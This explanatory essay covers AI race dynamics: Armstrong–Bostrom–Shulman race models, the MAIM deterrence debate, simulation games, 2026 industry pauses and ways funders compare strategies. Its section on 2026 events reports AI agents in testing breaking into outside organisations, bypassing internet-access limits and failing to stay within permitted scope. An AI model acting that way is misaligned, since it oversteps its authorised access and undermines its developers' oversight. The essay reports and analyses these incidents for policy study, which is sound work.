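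To try to predict how companies and states will act, researchers use mathematical models, analogies to past rivalries, and simulation games like the tabletop exercises that the *AI 2027* team ran.

### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has these parts:

- *n*, the number of teams
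- *c*, a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*
- *s*, the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)
- *e*, the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster)
- what the teams know about capabilities, which may be nothing, only their own, or everyone's

A team's score is its skill *c* minus its precautions *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. When *µ* is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by taking risks.

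Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, every team chooses

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

When *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formula gives complete safety for two teams. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 / 2, or 0.005. Winning is worth 1 to it, so it gains 0.005. But it already had an even chance of winning, and in that half of cases it now runs an extra risk of 0.01, so it also loses 0.005, which cancels the gain.

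With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so the same cut in safety loses a team 0.002 and still gains it 0.005. The teams therefore keep cutting until safety falls to 0.4. Winning is then worth only 0.4 on average, because the winner's AI has a 60 per cent chance of causing disaster, and a further cut would gain 0.002 and lose 0.002. Five teams take more risk than two because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose, even though they are no more reckless by nature.

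### Why knowing more can be dangerous

If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is still 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and would prefer that gamble to certain defeat. So the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could win only by dropping all precautions. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

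If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. The table shows the results of the formulas for all three cases when *µ* = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

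Teams that don't know the capabilities choose one safety level for all races, close or not. Once they know the capabilities, the leader in a close race becomes reckless, while a leader far ahead can be completely safe. The two teams were already completely safe without this knowledge, so it couldn't make any race safer and could only make the close ones more dangerous.

In this example, merging teams or reducing the enmity between them lowers the risk more than secrecy does. With five hostile teams, full information adds 7 percentage points to the risk. Merging the five into two removes at least 25 points, whatever the teams know, and halving the enmity between five fully informed teams removes 22. A strategist who remembered only the paper's most surprising result, that information can increase the risk, might work on secrecy when mergers or joint projects would achieve more. Armstrong and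 colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to one way of reducing enmity. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to share any extremely large profits, so the losers would have less reason to mind a rival's success.

Several assumptions produce the result about information. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. Cutting precautions always makes a team faster. Nobody can make an agreement or punish a reckless team. The teams also learn only about capability. A company that discovered its systems were more dangerous than it had thought might become more careful, but the model doesn't include such discoveries. Even within the model, when capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's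 capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability was close to the real situation in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. By 2026, companies were publishing test scores with each new model, which puts them nearer to the last column of the table.

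### What later models changed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes a single decision, but real companies decide again with every product. *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divide the race into many rounds. In each round, a team either pays for precautions or skips them and moves faster. Others may find out that a team skipped precautions, and customers then refuse its products for that round.

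Suppose two teams split a market worth 4 units per round in proportion to their speed. Precautions cost 1 unit per round, and a team that skips them is one and a half times as fast. If nobody can find out who is unsafe, the careful team earns 0.6 and the unsafe team 2.4. If the unsafe team has a one-half chance of being exposed and losing its share to the careful team, the careful team earns 1.8 on average and the unsafe team 1.2. So information about how teams behave can make a race safer, even if information about their capabilities makes it more dangerous. An inspector who could confirm a company's precautions without revealing how advanced its systems are would provide only the first kind of information.

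*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which an unsafe team risks its own winnings. A team that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of losing everything. If both teams are safe, each expects 59 points. If only one is safe, it gets 5.4 points and the unsafe team expects 121.6 × (1 − *p*). If both are unsafe, each expects 68 × (1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.7, a team does better by matching its rival. Against a safe rival, it expects 59 points by being safe and about 36 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it expects 5.4 by being safe and about 20 by being unsafe. For any *p* between about 0.52 and 0.92, it is stable for both teams to be safe and also for both to be unsafe. Below that range, only unsafe play is stable.

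In this middle range, the teams face a coordination problem. Each would act safely if it expected the other to, so a credible promise or a visible inspection might be enough to get both to act safely. Where *p* is low, promises have no effect unless someone changes the payoffs.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for two companies that can change their speed at any time. When the hazard is low, they race. At intermediate levels, they may race or pace themselves, and either pattern can last. Faster safety progress and giving more weight to the future both favour pacing. But even if safety work advances almost as fast as development can go, the companies may still race because each expects the other to.

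The *Falling Behind* experiment found that players take risks when they are losing. This matches the original model, where a close race is dangerous. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the same kind of race with leading language models and found that they followed extreme policies, while people's play varied more. Even a large number of races simulated with language models would therefore be a poor guide to what human executives will do.

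### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Governments face a similar choice about speed. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled states as weighing the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks when they decide whether to accelerate. But a government that is losing the race can also attack its rival's project.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued with the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument and answered its critics. The argument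 runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could build weapons that overwhelm its rivals, and might even neutralise their nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust it not to use them, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system.
3. They would rather sabotage the project than wait for it to succeed.
4. They could do so, because AI data centres are huge and hard to bury, security at most companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.
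5. Governments can foresee all this, so none of them makes an open attempt at dominance.

Sabotage might start with secret interference in a model's training and escalate to cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. To keep this under control, Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and accept inspections.

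The comparison with MAD makes MAIM sound better tested than it is. Under MAD, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM each threatens to strike first, before its rival finishes a project. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts Cold War logic, in which peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Wildeford also rejected the parallel in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Oscar Delaney argued that retaliation would be less reliable than under MAD and the attacker harder to identify.

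Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't require retaliation, and that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. They describe the comparison with MAD as a teaching aid, and call American action against Iran's nuclear programme a closer analogy. This answers the objection, but they can then no longer cite the best evidence for the plan, decades of rivalry without nuclear war. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

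### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Governments can't carry out the deterrence plan unless they know how close their rivals are to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they will. First, spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less equipment. Second, a breakthrough could come faster than agencies can respond. Third, there are many laboratories to watch. Fourth, spies who monitor a project can also steal from it, so each side has good reason to shut them out.

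Even if a state's intelligence agencies are usually right, most of their alarms about a rival's AI project could be false. Suppose the rival has a 5 per cent chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year. The agencies would notice 90 per cent of the time if it were close, and would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. About two in three alarms would then be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late.

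Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular. A state is supposed to gain access to a rival's projects by threatening to sabotage them, but it can't credibly threaten a project it can't observe. It could instead threaten targets such as factories or power stations, but that would be far more dangerous.

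The critics also say there is no clear threshold for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it where a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human involvement. MIRI objects that a state could approach this line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. By Anthropic's own count, Claude's share of the work of building the company's next AI models rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). If the figure keeps rising, it is hard to see why a rival would attack at 80 per cent and not at 70.

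In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague thresholds can deter too. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential services without ever defining "sufficiently", and no rival has brought down the power grid. This is a fair point about attacks, which are rare and obvious, but AI development goes on every day, and a country that wants to stay below a vague threshold can't easily tell which of its ordinary activities to stop.

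Escalation is harder still to predict. Hendrycks and Khoja quote *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which points out that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it. If so, the state may as well continue and hope that the attack fails. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

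Smaller attacks might only delay a project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on, but argue that it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They hope only to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. A few years' delay would be enough for that, but it might not deter a government that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds.

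In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney put rough probabilities on the argument, assuming the United States was in the lead. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought it 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if they did, 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

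The result would rise to 48 per cent if each of the three estimates were 15 points higher, and fall to 11 per cent if each were 15 points lower. The second step also has a problem, because it requires attacks to take place. If the threat worked so well that the United States never raced, there would be nothing to attack, and Delaney's calculation would count that success as a failure. His estimate is still useful, because a critic has to choose which of the three numbers to dispute.

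The critics propose different replacements. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily. Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would also protect data centres and the rest of society against attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want AI infrastructure that can survive an attack.

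These plans conflict directly with MAIM. Hendrycks argues that a heavily protected data centre suggests its owner is preparing to seize an advantage, while Mazarr thinks the protection removes the temptation to strike first. They disagree mainly because Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one side total dominance, while Hendrycks fears a sudden leap. If Mazarr is wrong about that, protected data centres would make a dangerous project harder to stop.

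### What people do in simulation games

In a game, players can try moves that no modeller thought to include. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play, two as governments and two as technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two actions of any kind, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and divides its effort among lines of AI research. No team learns the others' choices until all have committed. A facilitator then decides what happens.

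A typical session had 8 to 12 players. Players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as students. In at least 39 sessions, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement. Of the sessions held in person, 28 were in Britain or the United States and none was in China.

Races repeatedly made the world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. In most games, the companies moved faster than the governments could regulate them.

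Gruetzemacher and colleagues partly built that last pattern into the game by writing rules under which companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The result shows that most players didn't act early enough to prevent the race, but it can't show that real companies would behave as the rules assume. The facilitators also helped design the game and draw lessons from it, and they completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

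MIRI also reports that in two different tabletop exercises, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. The sample was small, but if governments behaved like this, sabotage would be one more setback for countries racing to build AI and wouldn't deter them from racing.

The results of these games cannot be read as probabilities. Suppose agreements had collapsed in 30 of the 43 games. That would imply a 70 per cent chance that a real agreement collapses, with a margin of error of about 14 points, only if each game were an independent draw from the situations real leaders might face. But the same three facilitators ran all the games and exchanged lessons between them. The players were mostly people already interested in AI risk, and they had nothing at stake. A hundred more games with the same rules and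 the same sort of players would shrink the margin but fix none of these problems.

A game can still reveal a flaw in a plan. If even one team of players finds a way around a proposed treaty in an afternoon, real governments might find it too.

### How the predictions compare with 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This policy closely resembles the race model with public capabilities, in which the leader's safety depends on its lead.

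Later events fit the race model less well. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and the company said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, after an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves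 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

OpenAI's rivals moved ahead with new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above OpenAI's best public model. Google announced a new flagship on 30 September. In the original model and in the *Falling Behind* experiment, a competitor that has just lost the lead takes more risks, but OpenAI held back a product.

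The repeated models could explain OpenAI's pauses. The company's failures had become public, a senator had opened an investigation, and another incident could have harmed it badly. It was in the position of an unsafe team that others have found out, and it was bearing some of the harm itself. The pauses may also have set OpenAI back less than they appeared to. If its unreleased systems were well ahead, it would have kept the lead despite a short delay, but outsiders can't check whether they were. Concern for safety among its leaders and staff would also explain the pauses, and the public can't distinguish between these motives from what it can see.

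In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and both companies promised to admit outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, public statements like these could matter when the hazard is intermediate, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. But the evaluators would observe development without limiting its speed, and one doubtful competitor may be enough to keep the others racing.

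The White House accord of 29 September has a similar weakness. President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it is easier to sign than to enforce, a problem that players of Intelligence Rising would recognise. Auditors could make it more likely that someone discovers unsafe work. In the model in *To regulate or not*, a higher chance of discovery changes behaviour, but a team caught working unsafely also loses its income. The accord leaves any such penalty to customers, investors and the courts.

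The main development between governments was a US–China channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments announced no inspections and no threshold that would trigger an attack. The talks are poor evidence for either Hendrycks's or Mazarr's view, because Hendrycks could call them a first step towards the communication that MAIM requires and Mazarr could call them the start of mutual reassurance. The lack of any public threat of sabotage doesn't refute MAIM, since sabotage might stay secret and AI systems had not yet fully taken over AI research.

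The simulation games matched the events most closely, because they had featured sudden crises, cyberattacks and fragile agreements, but those themes are broad enough to fit many possible years. The race models made more specific predictions, and the company pauses suggest that a model should include the chance of exposure and the harm a company suffers from its own accidents. All the pauses came after incidents or failed tests in the companies' own systems. A harder test would be a company that has had no accident and has a rival one month behind. The original model predicts that such a company will cut its precautions. If it slowed down anyway, and its rival did too, that would be much better evidence that companies can leave the race by agreement.

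## Combining interventions into strategies and comparing them

Most interventions against AI risk, like the grant for six more months of testing, have effects that depend on what other people do and when. A funder who scores each intervention separately will therefore often choose badly.

### Combinations and their order

Suppose the foundation wants the United States and China to limit AI development together. A campaign for a treaty might have, to use invented numbers, a 4 per cent chance of success by itself, because neither government could catch the other cheating. Research on verification might have a 1 per cent chance by itself, because nobody would be pressing governments to use it. Funding both would raise the chance to 15 per cent. Someone who added the separate chances would expect 5 per cent and might reject the plan.

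The order matters too, because the campaign needs the research to come first. But if the research takes too long, politicians may have stopped caring about AI by the time it's ready. *AI 2040* expects AI to dominate the 2028 American presidential election and a bold policy to follow in 2029, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi's 2026 review of responses to the scenario. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. A foundation that accepted both estimates would fund the research now and the campaign in 2028.

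### Putting probabilities on a causal chain

To estimate what the verification grant achieves, the foundation can list every step between the grant and a lower risk, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. The figures in the table are invented, except the third and fourth, which come from modelling of *AI 2040* that a commenter reported under the forum copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

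| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| The grant gets verification methods ready in time, when they otherwise wouldn't be | 0.10 |
| Both governments then sign a deal | 0.20 |
| The deal lasts until 2040 without serious damage | 0.50 |
| No secret project overtakes top human experts undetected before then | 0.90 |
| Drop in existential risk if all this happens | 0.20 |

The product is 0.0018, so the grant lowers existential risk by 0.18 of a percentage point.

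The first figure is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the methods have a 60 per cent chance of being ready with the grant and a 50 per cent chance without it, because other people are also working on them. The 50 per cent is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant, so the grant adds only 10 percentage points. A funder who entered 0.60 instead of 0.10 would get an answer six times the correct one.

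A chain can also make a plan look worse than it is, because it leaves out the benefit of partial success. Ryan Greenblatt thinks Plan A, the slowdown in *AI 2040*, would still do some good if governments carried it out badly, and that verification and strong transparency alone would help a lot. If a flawed deal still cut the risk by 5 points, the foundation should add 0.05 of a point to its estimate.

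### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom recommended differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. He assumed that if research continues, people will eventually develop nearly every important possible technology. If so, a permanent ban is unlikely to work, but changing which technology comes first might.

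Bostrom would prefer superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, which could build powerful weapons atom by atom. A well-controlled superintelligence could protect people from such weapons, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and superintelligence 20 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and works, it removes the danger from nanotechnology, so the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, so the total is 28 per cent. But putting superintelligence first may mean building it sooner, with less safety work done. If that raised the risk from superintelligence to 30 per cent, it would be better for nanotechnology to come first.

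Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's reasons for thinking that faster progress in computer hardware is undesirable. It would bring superintelligence closer, let developers succeed by brute force without much understanding, and give small, less careful projects a better chance.

The arguments for and against promoting brain emulation were more evenly balanced. Emulations might inherit human values and be easier to predict than an AI. But research on copying brains could produce brain-like AI before it produces a faithful copy. Even if emulations came first, building AI later might bring a second dangerous transition. Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for people who are pessimistic about solving the control problem and less worried about that second transition.

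This strategy depends on knowing which dangers lie ahead. Grace reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei, which starts from the fact that nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations. Something may usually stop civilisations before they spread through space. A hostile superintelligence is an unlikely cause, because it would probably spread through space itself and be just as visible. The danger might therefore come before AI, in which case delaying AI would be riskier than Bostrom thought. This is weak evidence, since the lack of visible aliens could also be because life rarely begins, and we are already past that step.

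The strategy also requires governments to control which technology advances, and *AI 2040* departs from Bostrom's view of hardware. In Plan A, governments hold back better algorithms and let AI improve mostly through more chips, which inspectors can count. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter preferred to restrict chips and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Another feared that researchers would find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest equipment, which would defeat any limit on large data centres. So whether more hardware is dangerous depends partly on what else governments can restrict.

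### Policies that people with different values could accept

People who disagree about what a good future is will also disagree about which technologies to speed up. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) looks for advice that doesn't require them to agree. It asks how the prospect of superintelligence should change someone's policy views, whatever those views are now. For example, the special circumstances of a world with superintelligence might lead a person to give economic equality more weight than they do today. The paper calls this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from every starting point.

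They call the policy goals that gain importance desiderata. The table shows some of them, with the circumstance behind each.

| Special circumstance | What should matter more |
|---|---|
| AI could make people vastly better off | Reaching safe superintelligence at all, and soon enough for people alive today to benefit |
| AI could destroy humanity | Affordable safety techniques and cautious developers |
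| A failure to cooperate could be catastrophic | The ability to take drastic steps to stabilise the world, if nothing else would work |
| Institutions can't adapt as fast as AI changes things | Keeping order and avoiding chaos |
| Everyone bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it | A share of the benefits for everyone |
| Nobody knows who will end up rich or powerful | Sharing gains, as in an insurance scheme |
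| Wealth becomes enormous | At least a little generosity |

The last row shows how people with different values could agree. In 2017, paying everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would have cost several times the world's output. If the economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, the same payment would cost about 5 per cent of output. Someone who cares only slightly about poverty could then support the payment, though they would have opposed it at the 2017 cost.

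The argument depends on most people caring less about extra wealth and power the more they already have. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. A ruler who wants unlimited power would take the gamble, and may be the person whose agreement matters most.

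The desiderata can also conflict, and Bostrom and colleagues don't rank them. Stabilising the world might require intensive global surveillance or a single world authority, and either could take power away from ordinary people. Still, the list helps find weaknesses in a plan. Under Plan A, for example, every American receives a yearly payment, and other countries receive access to AI and a share of the wealth. But Alexander describes those countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", so the plan spreads wealth much more widely than power.

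### Plans for different amounts of political will

A strategist also needs to know what to do if governments won't cooperate. Greenblatt sorts plans by how much political will there is to reduce the risk. He also contributed to *AI 2040*, which outlines five plans.

| Plan | What happens | Whose support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| S | Governments shut down dangerous AI development | The leading governments, for a very long time |
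| A | The United States and China slow down together and inspect each other's data centres | Both governments |
| B | The United States sabotages rival projects to gain time | The American government |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | That company's leaders |
| D | Companies race, and worried employees do what they can | A few employees |

Plan B carries the same danger of escalation as the deterrence proposals of Hendrycks and his colleagues.

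Plan A assumes that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, because few companies make them and most are in enormous data centres. It also assumes that China would sign, because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Both countries would let AI reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, then hold it there under heavy guard while those systems work on how to make superintelligence safe.

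Plan A recommends its deal over a shutdown mainly because agreements tend to break down. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, although the START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades. In the modelling, Plan A's deal has an even chance of collapsing or badly degrading by 2040. If the deal starts in 2030 and faces the same risk every year, that risk is about 7 per cent a year, and the chance of lasting fifty years is about 3 per cent. A shutdown would need to last at least that long if safety research went slowly. But the yearly risk might fall as governments get used to the inspections, which would help a shutdown more than it would help Plan A.

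Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people and AI systems working together on safety to settle on wrong answers. He still thinks it could be worth trying, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown. One of the scenario's authors conceded that Plan S "might even be better".

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a more detailed guide to Plan C by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen. They assume a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months. The company keeps improving its systems until they are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to do so. It doesn't pause earlier because more capable systems can do more of the safety work. Along the way, it has its AI systems develop verification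 methods and demonstrate the dangers, which might persuade governments to move to Plan A or B.

Greenblatt and Larsen admit that even if the company follows this guide, misaligned AI taking over is arguably the most likely outcome. They recommend the guide only as the best use of very limited time. It also requires the company to keep its AI systems under control until the pause, because the lead it had saved would be useless if its safeguards failed earlier.

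When there is even less will, *Ten people on the inside*, written at Redwood Research, recommends developing safety techniques that a company can use on a low budget. If the leading company is irresponsible, more careful companies behind it should focus on safety research that the leader could adopt. This plan fails if the leader won't adopt even cheap techniques.

### Comparing two strategies

The foundation doesn't know which level of political will it will face. Suppose strategy A is a treaty campaign backed by verification research, and strategy B is work on cheap safety techniques. The table uses invented numbers to show how many percentage points of existential risk each would remove.

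| Political will | Probability | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 10 | 3 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Low | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The expected value of A is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.6, and that of B is 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, so A ranks higher.

If the foundation is slightly less hopeful and moves five percentage points of probability from high will to low, A falls to 2.1 and B only to 2.45, so B is better.

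This is a sensitivity test, which changes an assumption to see whether the conclusion changes. Here, a shift of just over one percentage point in the probability of high political will is enough to reverse the conclusion, and nobody can tell a 20 per cent chance from a 19 per cent chance. The conclusion is just as sensitive to the payoffs. If A removed 9.5 points of risk under high will instead of 10, the strategies would tie.

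The foundation can get a firmer answer by working out when each strategy is better. B is better if the chance of high will is below 12.5 per cent, and A is better if it is above about 22 per cent, however the remaining probability is divided between middling and low will. Between 12.5 and about 22 per cent, the answer depends on that division. So the foundation needs only a rough estimate if it is confident that the chance of high will is well outside that range.

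The probabilities may also depend on what the foundation does. If the campaign shifted five percentage points of probability from low will to high, A would be worth 3.1. B would still be worth 2.5, because it includes no campaign.

### Robust choices and portfolios

B looks more robust because it removes at least 2 points of risk whatever the political will, whereas A may remove none. But choosing B means giving up 7 points of risk reduction if political will turns out to be high, while choosing A never means giving up more than 2. The foundation therefore has to decide whether it worries more about achieving nothing or about missing a rare chance to achieve a lot.

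Researchers in other fields have methods for planning under this kind of uncertainty. Writing about climate policy in 2023, Gambhir and Lempert recommended looking systematically for shocks that could derail a plan, such as a pandemic or a war that disrupts energy supplies, and then making the plan less vulnerable to them. The foundation could do the same for a change of president, a secret data centre or a sudden improvement in algorithms.

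Another approach is to prefer plans that need fewer things to go right. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher favour building an "Off Switch" and halting development. Their report suggests that, of the four scenarios they considered, this one depends on the fewest conditions. But counting conditions can mislead. A plan with two conditions, each with a 10 per cent chance, will work 1 per cent of the time, while a plan with five conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance, will work 33 per cent of the time.

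The foundation could also split its money between strategies. If each half of the budget buys half of the effect, a portfolio of A and B is worth 2.55, which is slightly worse than A alone but less risky. The first grants in an area often do the most good. If half the budget bought 70 per cent of each strategy's effect, the portfolio would be worth 3.57, much more than either strategy alone. But a treaty campaign might fail completely below a certain size, in which case the half spent on A would be wasted and the portfolio would be worth only 1.75.

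*A playbook for AI risk reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* recommends a portfolio of safety research, standards and monitoring, better information security, and successful, careful AI companies. Each might help even if the others went badly. Including the companies is controversial because many people concerned about AI risk think another leading company makes the race worse. A funder who supported both such a company and a campaign to slow AI down could be paying for two projects that cancel each other out.

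If the foundation expects to learn more, it should also consider how easily it could change course. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, a moratorium and an attempt by one side to gain a decisive advantage. Countries that start by cooperating can later tighten the limits or break away, but a country that first seeks an advantage will find it much harder to cooperate later because it has already intensified the race. This favours trying cooperation first, unless the delay would make a country lose its only chance of staying ahead.

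### Common mistakes

Some plans depend on a person or organisation that doesn't exist. *AI 2040* deliberately assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, but tries to predict how other countries would really behave. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario requires politicians to accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028. Kokotajlo has argued that it is still good to recommend "what would actually be good" to people who probably won't listen. That's a reasonable defence of publishing the plan, but a foundation deciding whether to fund it still has to estimate how likely such a government is. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* similarly imagines a developer, Magma, whose only goal is to reduce the risk of a takeover, whereas real AI companies also have investors and customers.

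Writing a plan out as a story can expose this mistake, because somebody in the story has to carry out each step. Kokotajlo's team calls this "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare. A quicker check is to write the name of a real person or office next to every step. The plan isn't finished if a step can only be assigned to a group as vague as "the international community".

Funders also count the same benefit twice. In the treaty example, the campaign and the research together had a 15 per cent chance of success. Without the campaign, the chance would drop by 14 percentage points, and without the research by 11. If each team correctly reports the difference it made, they will claim 25 points between them. The foundation should estimate the benefit of the whole package once instead of adding up the claims.

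The same mistake can happen with reductions in risk. If safety research and a treaty would each halve a 20 per cent risk, and the two work independently, 5 per cent remains when both are used. Adding the two 10-point reductions would wrongly give zero. It is also easy to count time twice. In Plan C, the company can't use its whole lead for the pause, because the AI systems that take over afterwards need some of it to proceed safely.

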